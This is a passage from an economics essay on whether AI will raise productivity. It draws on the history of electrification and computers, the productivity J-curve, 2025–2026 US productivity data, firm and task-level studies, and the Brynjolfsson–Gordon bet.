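Firms also need complementary investments, the other changes that make the technology useful. Firms that install large planning systems almost always spend several times more on redesigning work and training staff than on hardware and software. Whole industries have to adjust too. Online shopping made up only 0.2% of US retail sales in 1999, at the height of the excitement about it. It took nearly two more decades to approach 10% because retailers had to build warehouses and delivery networks and customers had to change their habits.

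Slow growth today is therefore compatible with fast growth later, but the argument does not show that fast growth will come, or when. That depends on whether AI is a general-purpose technology and whether firms succeed in making the changes it needs.

### Factory electrification

The main historical case is the spread of electricity through American factories. Brynjolfsson had used it in 1993 as an example of poor management, but in 2017 he and his co-authors used it to show how long it can take to learn to manage a new technology well.

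Citing Paul David's research, *The Dynamo the Computer and ChatGPT* reports that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories around 1900. At least half of US factories still had no electricity in 1919, about 30 years after modern alternating current began to spread.

Factory owners first switched to electricity because it was a cheaper source of power. The larger gains came from rearranging the machines once each had its own motor, which also made assembly lines practical. The new layout took as long as 30 years to become common. Established manufacturers had little reason to switch, because they knew how to run the old layout well and the new one was at first only slightly better.

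National figures fit this history. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn’t Technology Sped Up Productivity?*, productivity grew by less than 1.5% a year in the first 25 years after the electric motor and the internal combustion engine arrived, then about twice as fast for ten years from 1915. Because the two technologies spread at the same time, the figures cannot show how much of the speed-up came from electricity.

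### The J-curve

Reorganisation also distorts the productivity figures. Statisticians count the hours that staff spend redesigning a business, but they don't count the redesigned business as capital, so measured productivity falls too low at first. Later the new way of working raises output, and because it was never counted as capital, the increase appears to come entirely from greater efficiency. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson called this pattern the productivity J-curve, an analogy suggested by the economist Larry Summers.

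A hypothetical firm's staff work 100 hours a week and make 100 units. One week they spend 10 of those hours redesigning their work, so they make only 90 units. Afterwards they make 105 units in 100 hours. In the table, the redesign is worth 10 units, the number the staff could have made in the same time.

| | Hours | Units made | Value of the redesign | Measured output per hour | True output per hour |
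|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| During | 100 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| After | 100 | 105 | 0 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

Measured productivity falls by 10%, from 100 units to 90, and then rises by 16.7%, to 105. The true gain is 5%. If the five extra units are just the return on the redesign, which is a form of capital, then TFP has not risen. Standard accounts leave this capital out, so they count its output as TFP growth.

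For a whole economy, Brynjolfsson and colleagues expressed the error as:

measured TFP growth − true TFP growth = (uncounted capital's share of income × its growth) − (uncounted investment as a share of output × its growth)

If uncounted capital earns 5% of income and grows by 10% a year, while uncounted investment equals 4% of output and grows by 30% a year, measured TFP growth is too low by 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7 percentage points. If investment later levels off while the capital stock still grows by 10%, measured growth is too high by 0.5 points. Once both stop growing, the error in the growth rate disappears.

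The J-curve brings part of the mismeasurement explanation back into the argument for lags. The unmeasured item is investment by firms, whereas the debate about Google and Facebook concerned benefits to consumers. The delay is also real, since the firm in the example gains nothing until it finishes the redesign.

For AI, the effect was still small in 2017. Companies had put about $80 billion into driverless vehicles over three years and had sold almost none. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated that this could have lowered measured labour productivity by about 0.1% a year. That could explain only a small part of the slowdown.

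### Estimates for computers

Computers had been around long enough for a fuller test. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, estimated that TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figures once they counted the intangible capital linked to computer hardware and software.

They inferred the amount of this capital from share prices, as Brynjolfsson, Hitt and Yang had done in 2002. For some types of IT, $1 of recorded investment could correspond to as much as $12 of total capital. The method overstates hidden capital if share prices are high because a firm has little competition or because investors are too optimistic.

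The effect on growth rates is less helpful to the lags explanation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported these figures in 2020, after adjusting for intangible capital linked to IT and to research and development:

| TFP growth, % a year | 1995–2004 | Since 2005 | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 1.63 | 0.40 | 1.23 |
| Adjusted | 2.20 | 0.71 | 1.49 |

Growth was faster than the official figures showed in both periods, but the adjustment was larger in the first, so correcting the figures makes the slowdown larger. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf had found the same for labour productivity. Hidden investment in computers therefore does not explain why growth fell after 2004. The lags explanation now rests on the claim that the gains from computers had faded and those from AI had not yet arrived.

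### Was the 1990s revival a one-off?

Robert Gordon agreed that the gains from computers had faded, but he did not expect another wave. He saw the revival as a one-time gain from installing computers across the economy, much as indoor plumbing had brought a large improvement that could not be repeated. On this view, slow growth after 2004 was a return to normal. Byrne and colleagues offer some support, arguing that the easiest gains were gone by the mid-2000s because firms had already used IT to reorganise the supply chain from factory to shop and to cut administrative work.

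Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson replied that one technology can bring several waves of growth. US productivity growth slowed between 1924 and 1932, after the first gains from electricity and the internal combustion engine, but then averaged 2.7% a year from 1933 to 1940. The economy was also recovering from the Great Depression in those later years, so the faster growth is weak evidence of a second wave from the same technologies. The example shows only that Gordon could be wrong about computers. The low R-squared does not refute his forecast either, because he based it on his view of what new technologies can do as well as on recent growth rates.

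### Comparing AI only with successes

Steam, electricity and computers all started slowly and later raised productivity, but economists chose them as examples because they succeeded. Technologies that fail also have little effect on productivity in their early years. Nuclear power and supersonic flight would have looked much like electricity at that stage, so a slow start cannot show whether AI will eventually raise productivity.

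Brynjolfsson and colleagues pointed to a bias in the other direction. Any list of current innovations favours mature technologies, which tend to be improving more slowly, and leaves out early ideas that may become important. This is a fair reply to people who see nothing promising, but it does not make the historical comparison more reliable. A better test, which can be applied before AI's effect on productivity is known, is whether AI has the features of a general-purpose technology. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cited a 2019 study of online job advertisements by Avi Goldfarb, Bledi Taska and Florenta Teodoridis, who found that machine learning was an especially strong candidate for such a technology.

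### Can anyone refute the lags explanation?

Supporters of the lags explanation can say that the gains have arrived if productivity growth speeds up, and that they are still to come if it stays slow. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conceded in 2020 that the optimistic argument is "difficult to falsify" until events settle it over the next few decades.

The J-curve makes the explanation even harder to test. In *Understanding AI and Productivity* (2026), an essay for the Economic Innovation Group, Syverson wrote that a new technology can depress measured productivity growth for well over a decade. He added that even persistently slow growth alongside wide use of AI would not show that AI was having no effect. So no one could refute the explanation from national figures alone in any reasonable time.

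It does, however, imply other things that researchers can check sooner:

- Firms that adopt AI should be spending heavily on training, data and the redesign of work. If they buy the software and change little else, they are not building the capital that the J-curve requires.
- Their measured productivity should dip or stagnate at first and improve as they gain experience.
- Gains should be larger at firms that reorganise than at firms that use AI within their old routines.
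- Industries that adopted AI early and widely should speed up before the others.

If the lags explanation is right, investors should also value firms with a lot of AI-related intangible capital above the cost of their equipment. But they would also do so if those firms were only taking business from rivals, or if investors had false hopes for AI. The pattern of gains over time is more informative. If AI brought no improvement even to firms that had used it for years and reorganised around it, the lags explanation would be hard to defend, whatever the national figures showed.

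## AI so far: what national, industry, company and workplace data show

US productivity has grown faster since the pandemic than it did in the 2010s, and by 2026 economists disagreed about whether AI had caused any of the faster growth. In 1993 and 2017, by contrast, they were trying to explain why a promising technology had not raised growth.

### The "harvest phase"

In February 2026 Brynjolfsson wrote in the *Financial Times* that US productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the 1.4% average of the past decade. He believed the economy was leaving the investment phase of the J-curve and entering a "harvest phase". Ma (2026) sets out his reasoning in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*. The government had just cut its estimate of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while forecasters expected fourth-quarter GDP growth of 3.7%.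 Brynjolfsson inferred that productivity had risen, because almost the same number of people were producing more.

Brynjolfsson has a financial stake in the adoption of AI. He, Rock and Andrew McAfee co-founded Workhelix, a consultancy that helps companies use AI, as McAfee discloses in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* (2026).

The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated productivity growth for 2025 at 2.2%, in the March release of *Productivity and Costs* (2026). This compares the average for 2025 with the average for 2024. Comparing the fourth quarters of the two years gave 2.8%, close to Brynjolfsson's figure. By September the Bureau had lowered the two estimates to 2.1% and 2.5%, after halving its figure for fourth-quarter output growth.

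| Year | Growth in output per hour, nonfarm business |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 2.1% |
| 2022 | −1.5% |
| 2023 | 2.0% |
| 2024 | 3.0% |
| 2025 | 2.1% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

Productivity therefore grew more slowly in 2025 than in 2024, which would be unexpected if a harvest had just begun. The latest yearly figure comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports stronger growth for the third quarter of 2026, at an annual rate of 3.6%. Single quarters vary a lot, though. The annual rate was 5.2% in the third quarter of 2025 and 0.8% in the first quarter of 2026.

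The job revision that Brynjolfsson relied on may also be less reliable than it looks. Fleming (2026), in *Q1 2026*, an analysis for the Productivity Institute, explains that many firms include unauthorised immigrants in the total headcount they report to the government but leave them out of unemployment insurance reports, which require names and Social Security numbers. Statisticians use the insurance reports to correct the headcount. If the gap between the two widened in 2024 and 2025, this mismeasurement would understate growth in hours and overstate growth in productivity. Nobody knows the size of the error.

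The "harvest" claim also fits poorly with the J-curve. On the J-curve, measured productivity growth is too low while uncounted investment is rising quickly, and companies were still increasing their spending on AI in 2026. Wiseman (2026) reported in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* that investment in information processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in that quarter. If firms were increasing their spending on training and reorganisation at anything like that rate, the investment phase had not ended. Syverson wrote in an August essay for the Economic Innovation Group that it was too early to say with much precision where AI was on the curve.

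### Whether AI caused the speed-up

Syverson put productivity growth at about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, compared with about 1.5% in the 2010s. He started from mid-2022 because he thought the large productivity swing during the pandemic was mostly spurious, caused by changes in who was working and how intensively firms used their staff and equipment. An extra 0.7 percentage points a year would make GDP per person 7% higher after a decade.

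He thought AI alone was unlikely to have started the acceleration, because AI investment was still small in 2022. Americans were also changing jobs and starting businesses more often as the pandemic eased, which fits the timing better. But he said AI could be contributing by now, and would become a more plausible cause the longer the faster growth lasted.

The Kansas City Fed saw the timing as more favourable to AI, noting that productivity's climb from the third quarter of 2022 coincided with generative AI, which produces text, images or code, coming into wide use. But OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of November 2022, and companies could hardly have reorganised around it within a few months. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) concluded that AI's effect on national productivity appeared small so far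 and that the recent pickup mostly predated generative AI.

Rock explains the timing differently. He told McAfee that the AI now showing up in the statistics is probably the machine learning of the 2010s, and that generative AI is too new to have had an effect. This would fit the delay that the J-curve predicts. But few firms had made much use of the older technology. MIT FutureTech research cited by Fleming found that in 2021 only 2% of non-technology companies in the S&P 500 had deeply integrated AI into their business processes, compared with 15% of technology companies.

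The labour market has changed since the acceleration began. In Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026), economists described weak hiring, low layoffs and workers staying in their jobs. One thought this was holding productivity back, because people often move to jobs that suit them better. If so, one of Syverson's alternative causes had faded by late 2026 while productivity continued to grow. AI could then explain more of the growth, but so could anything else that began after 2022.

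Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist at Oxford, doubted that productivity growth had sped up much. In *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), he compared headline growth of 1.8% in the fourth quarter of 2025 with a San Francisco Fed measure that removes the effect of working people and machines harder. By that measure, productivity had grown by only 0.2% over the year.

The comparison exaggerates the effect of the business cycle. The first figure is one quarter's growth at an annual rate, and the second covers a full year. Frey calls both labour productivity, but the series he links to is for TFP, which also leaves out gains from giving workers more equipment. Those gains could explain much of the difference in a period of very heavy investment. Even so, 0.2% is very low and hard to reconcile with the view that AI had already made firms much more efficient. Gordon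 made a similar adjustment for the cycle in 1999, and several more years of data largely overturned his result.

### The 1993 calculation, repeated for AI

Brynjolfsson's 1993 calculation suggested that computers had added less than a tenth of a percentage point a year to growth, too little to notice in national figures. The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much AI equipment could matter now. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta made about $410 billion of capital investments in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. That is about 1.3% of US GDP. As an illustration, suppose that all of it was for AI in the United States and earned the 20% return that Brynjolfsson assumed for computers:

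1.3% × 20% ≈ 0.3% of GDP

One year's investment would then make GDP about 0.3% larger once the equipment was in use, several times the yearly effect he calculated for computers. This estimate is too high in some respects because these companies also build abroad, spend on things other than AI, and replace old equipment. It may also understate some gains, since AI chips lose value quickly and so must earn a higher return to cover their cost, and the firms that use AI may gain more than they pay for it.

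So by 2025 AI spending was probably large enough to affect the national figures, but by this calculation it contributed little to an acceleration that began in 2022, when spending was far lower. Because the calculation assumes the return on AI investment, as the growth accounts of the 1990s did for IT, it cannot show whether the investment was wise.

### Sectors and the spread of AI

National figures cannot separate the effects of AI from those of everything else that changed after 2020. Comparing sectors is more informative, because general causes such as the business cycle should not favour the sectors that use AI most. Syverson made this comparison using the Census Bureau's 2025 survey of AI use. Adoption was highest in information, finance and professional services, and lowest in mining, construction, and hotels and restaurants.

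He calculated each sector's contribution to national productivity growth by multiplying the sector's own productivity growth by its share of all hours worked. A sector with a tenth of the hours and 1% growth contributes 0.1 percentage points. He then subtracted the average contribution in 2007–19 from the average in 2019–25 and compared the change with the share of companies using AI.

Sectors that used more AI improved more, but the correlation was weak enough that it could be due to chance. Retailing was the main exception, with low AI use and a large improvement. Without retailing, the correlation is more than twice as large and much less likely to be due to chance, but Syverson warned against simply dropping that sector. Another reason for caution is that McKinsey found retailing also contributed heavily to the 1990s revival, largely through better business methods. A sector can therefore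 speed up for reasons that have little to do with how much of a new technology it buys.

Stiroh's results for computers were much clearer, partly because he could compare dozens of industries after firms had been buying computers for decades. Syverson had far fewer sectors to compare. A weak link is compatible with all of the explanations, though a strong one would have been evidence against false hopes and against the idea that AI users merely take business from rivals in their own sector.

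The share of firms using AI is also a poor measure of how much they use it. Martin Baily, who wrote about computers and the productivity slowdown with Gordon in 1988, has now written about AI and productivity with Byrne and two others. Their paper, *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (2026), compares several surveys, and Fleming reports the figures for the S&P 500.

| Survey | Group | Result |
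|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, March 2026 | Representative sample of US firms | About 17% use AI |
| McKinsey, November 2025 | Mostly large companies | 88% use AI |
| Gallup, fourth quarter of 2025 | US workers | 50% have used AI at work, 13% use it daily |
| MIT FutureTech, 2025 | Technology companies in the S&P 500 | 50% have deeply integrated AI |
| MIT FutureTech, 2025 | Other companies in the S&P 500 | Under 6% have deeply integrated AI |

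Small changes in survey wording also affect the measured rate of AI use. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI to produce goods or services, and 10% said they did. It then began asking about use in any business function, which raised the share.

The last two rows of the table matter most for productivity because, under the lags explanation, large gains come only after firms reorganise. Almost no firms outside the technology sector had done so by 2025. This resembles the late 1990s, when much of the speed-up in productivity growth came from making computers. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, whom Ma quotes, saw a similar pattern in information and communications technology, where output rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment fell. Brown took this as a sign that AI was making a large contribution, but demand for data centres and chips would also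 raise the sector's output.

Baily and his co-authors were more hopeful about the future. They found suggestive evidence that generative AI is a general-purpose technology, including that it has already led to further products such as coding assistants. They also think it makes research more efficient, which could raise growth for much longer than a one-time improvement at each firm would.

### Company surveys and the J-curve

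Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 80% said AI had not affected their company's productivity over the previous three years, although most of the companies used it. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

The executives' answers are consistent with both lags and false hopes. Executives can't measure exactly how much AI has changed output per hour, and they could easily miss a gain of 1%. Their forecasts can also be wrong. Still, if AI had already transformed most companies, their managers would probably have noticed.

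*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests the J-curve more directly, using Census Bureau data on American manufacturers in 2017 and 2021. It found that using AI in production at first reduced productivity and profits. Factories held more unfinished goods, bought more robots and cut staff, as one would expect of firms in the middle of a costly reorganisation. Those that had adopted AI before 2017 later grew faster.

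The lags explanation predicts this pattern, which is better evidence than a historical comparison with electricity. But the faster growth was among early adopters that survived. If AI helped put others out of business, looking only at survivors overstates the later gains. The study also predates ChatGPT and covers a sector where AI means things like machine vision and predicting breakdowns, so office software may follow a different course. Brynjolfsson co-wrote the study.

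The initial losses were concentrated in older businesses. About a third of their losses came from abandoning structured management practices, such as tracking production targets, when they brought in AI. Brynjolfsson would have called this mismanagement in 1993. The study therefore supports both explanations, since part of the early dip came from learning to use AI and part from a mistake that better managers could have avoided.

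### Customer support, coding and the people who check

The largest gains appear in studies of individual tasks. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied customer-support agents who received an AI assistant that suggested replies. The company gave agents the assistant at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting. Frey puts the average productivity gain at about 14%, with little benefit for the most experienced agents. Some agents gained as much as 34%, according to Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025).

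This is strong evidence against the extreme form of false hopes, in which AI is useless. It does not show how much a whole company gains. Support agents handle many similar requests, and it is fairly easy to tell whether they have solved a customer's problem.

Results for programmers are less consistent. Frey cites a randomised trial by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, in which experienced developers took about 19% longer to work on software they knew well when they could use AI. They lost time writing instructions, waiting, and correcting the results. The trial used tools from early 2025, and models have improved greatly since, so it is weak evidence about today's tools.

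In more recent work, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. MIT Sloan reported the findings in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

A simple calculation shows how both figures could be true. Suppose that writing code takes 36% of the work behind each release, and that design, testing and approval take the other 64%. If AI makes the writing 2.8 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, each release takes

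0.64 + (0.36 ÷ 2.8) ≈ 0.77

of the time it took before, and the same staff can produce about 30% more releases. Even if writing the code took no time at all, they could produce only 56% more. The shares here are invented to fit the result, and more coding activity does not always mean faster coding.

In 1993, Brynjolfsson described the time people need to check and approve work as a bottleneck, but Frey presents this bottleneck as largely new. He argues that computers did exact calculations and helped people find documents, whereas AI writes the documents and can make plausible mistakes. An expert must check them, so the net gain is the time saved on the draft minus the time spent checking it. He mentions Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading New York law firm that filed a court motion with citations invented by AI. The opposing lawyers found the errors.

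Frey is right that AI's output needs more checking than a spreadsheet's arithmetic, but computers did not avoid the checking bottleneck as completely as he suggests. If firms can reduce it by building better tests or learning which work they can safely leave unchecked, the modest gains so far reflect a lag. But if every important document still needs an expert to read it closely, expectations for AI are too high in fields such as law and medicine. Frey also warns that firms that hire fewer junior staff will eventually run short of people able to do the checking.

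### What these data miss

Free AI tools may benefit consumers in ways that GDP does not count. Collis and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy*, asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. From the answers, they estimated that it was worth $97 billion to US consumers in 2024 beyond what those consumers paid for it, equal to about 0.3% of GDP. The estimate is rough because people have little practice putting a price on something free. Most of this benefit falls outside market production, as does the benefit of the earlier online services that Byrne and colleagues discussed.

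Price indexes may be a bigger problem. Carollo and colleagues note that software prices have risen, perhaps partly because companies have added AI features. If price indexes do not adjust for those features, the official figures understate growth. Brynjolfsson gave the same warning in 1993 about other improvements in quality. No one has yet estimated the size of this understatement.

There is little direct evidence on redistribution. Researchers would need to track the sales of companies that adopt AI and of their closest competitors to see whether the adopters' gains match the competitors' losses. Profits are a less direct test, since redistribution should make heavy users of AI more profitable. In February 2026, Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, saw no sign of AI in the profit margins of S&P 500 companies outside the seven largest technology firms.

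Workers' share of output has fallen to about 53%, around its lowest level since records began in 1947, and real wages have risen slowly. This trend may be unrelated to AI. It is a different kind of redistribution, from employees to owners, which can happen even when total output grows.

### The bet

Brynjolfsson and Gordon have a public bet on productivity growth in the 2020s. Brynjolfsson wins if US private nonfarm business productivity grows by an average of more than 1.8% a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. The stake is $400, though Brynjolfsson told Marketplace that the bet was more about reputation. Gordon expected AI to help productivity, but much less than electricity or computers had, and pointed out that growth had averaged only 1.1% in the 2010s.

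Brynjolfsson is well ahead. From the end of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026 productivity grew by 2.2% a year, as Times of Oman reported. If that figure holds, the growth needed over the remaining three and a quarter years is roughly

(10 × 1.8 − 6.75 × 2.2) ÷ 3.25 ≈ 1.0% a year.

Even a return to Gordon's figure for the 2010s would let Brynjolfsson win narrowly, although later revisions could change the result.

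A win for Brynjolfsson would not show that AI caused the productivity growth. The bet counts growth from before and after ChatGPT's release equally, and it includes any lasting effects of the pandemic and any errors in the count of hours worked. Gordon could lose the bet and still be right that AI matters less than electricity did.
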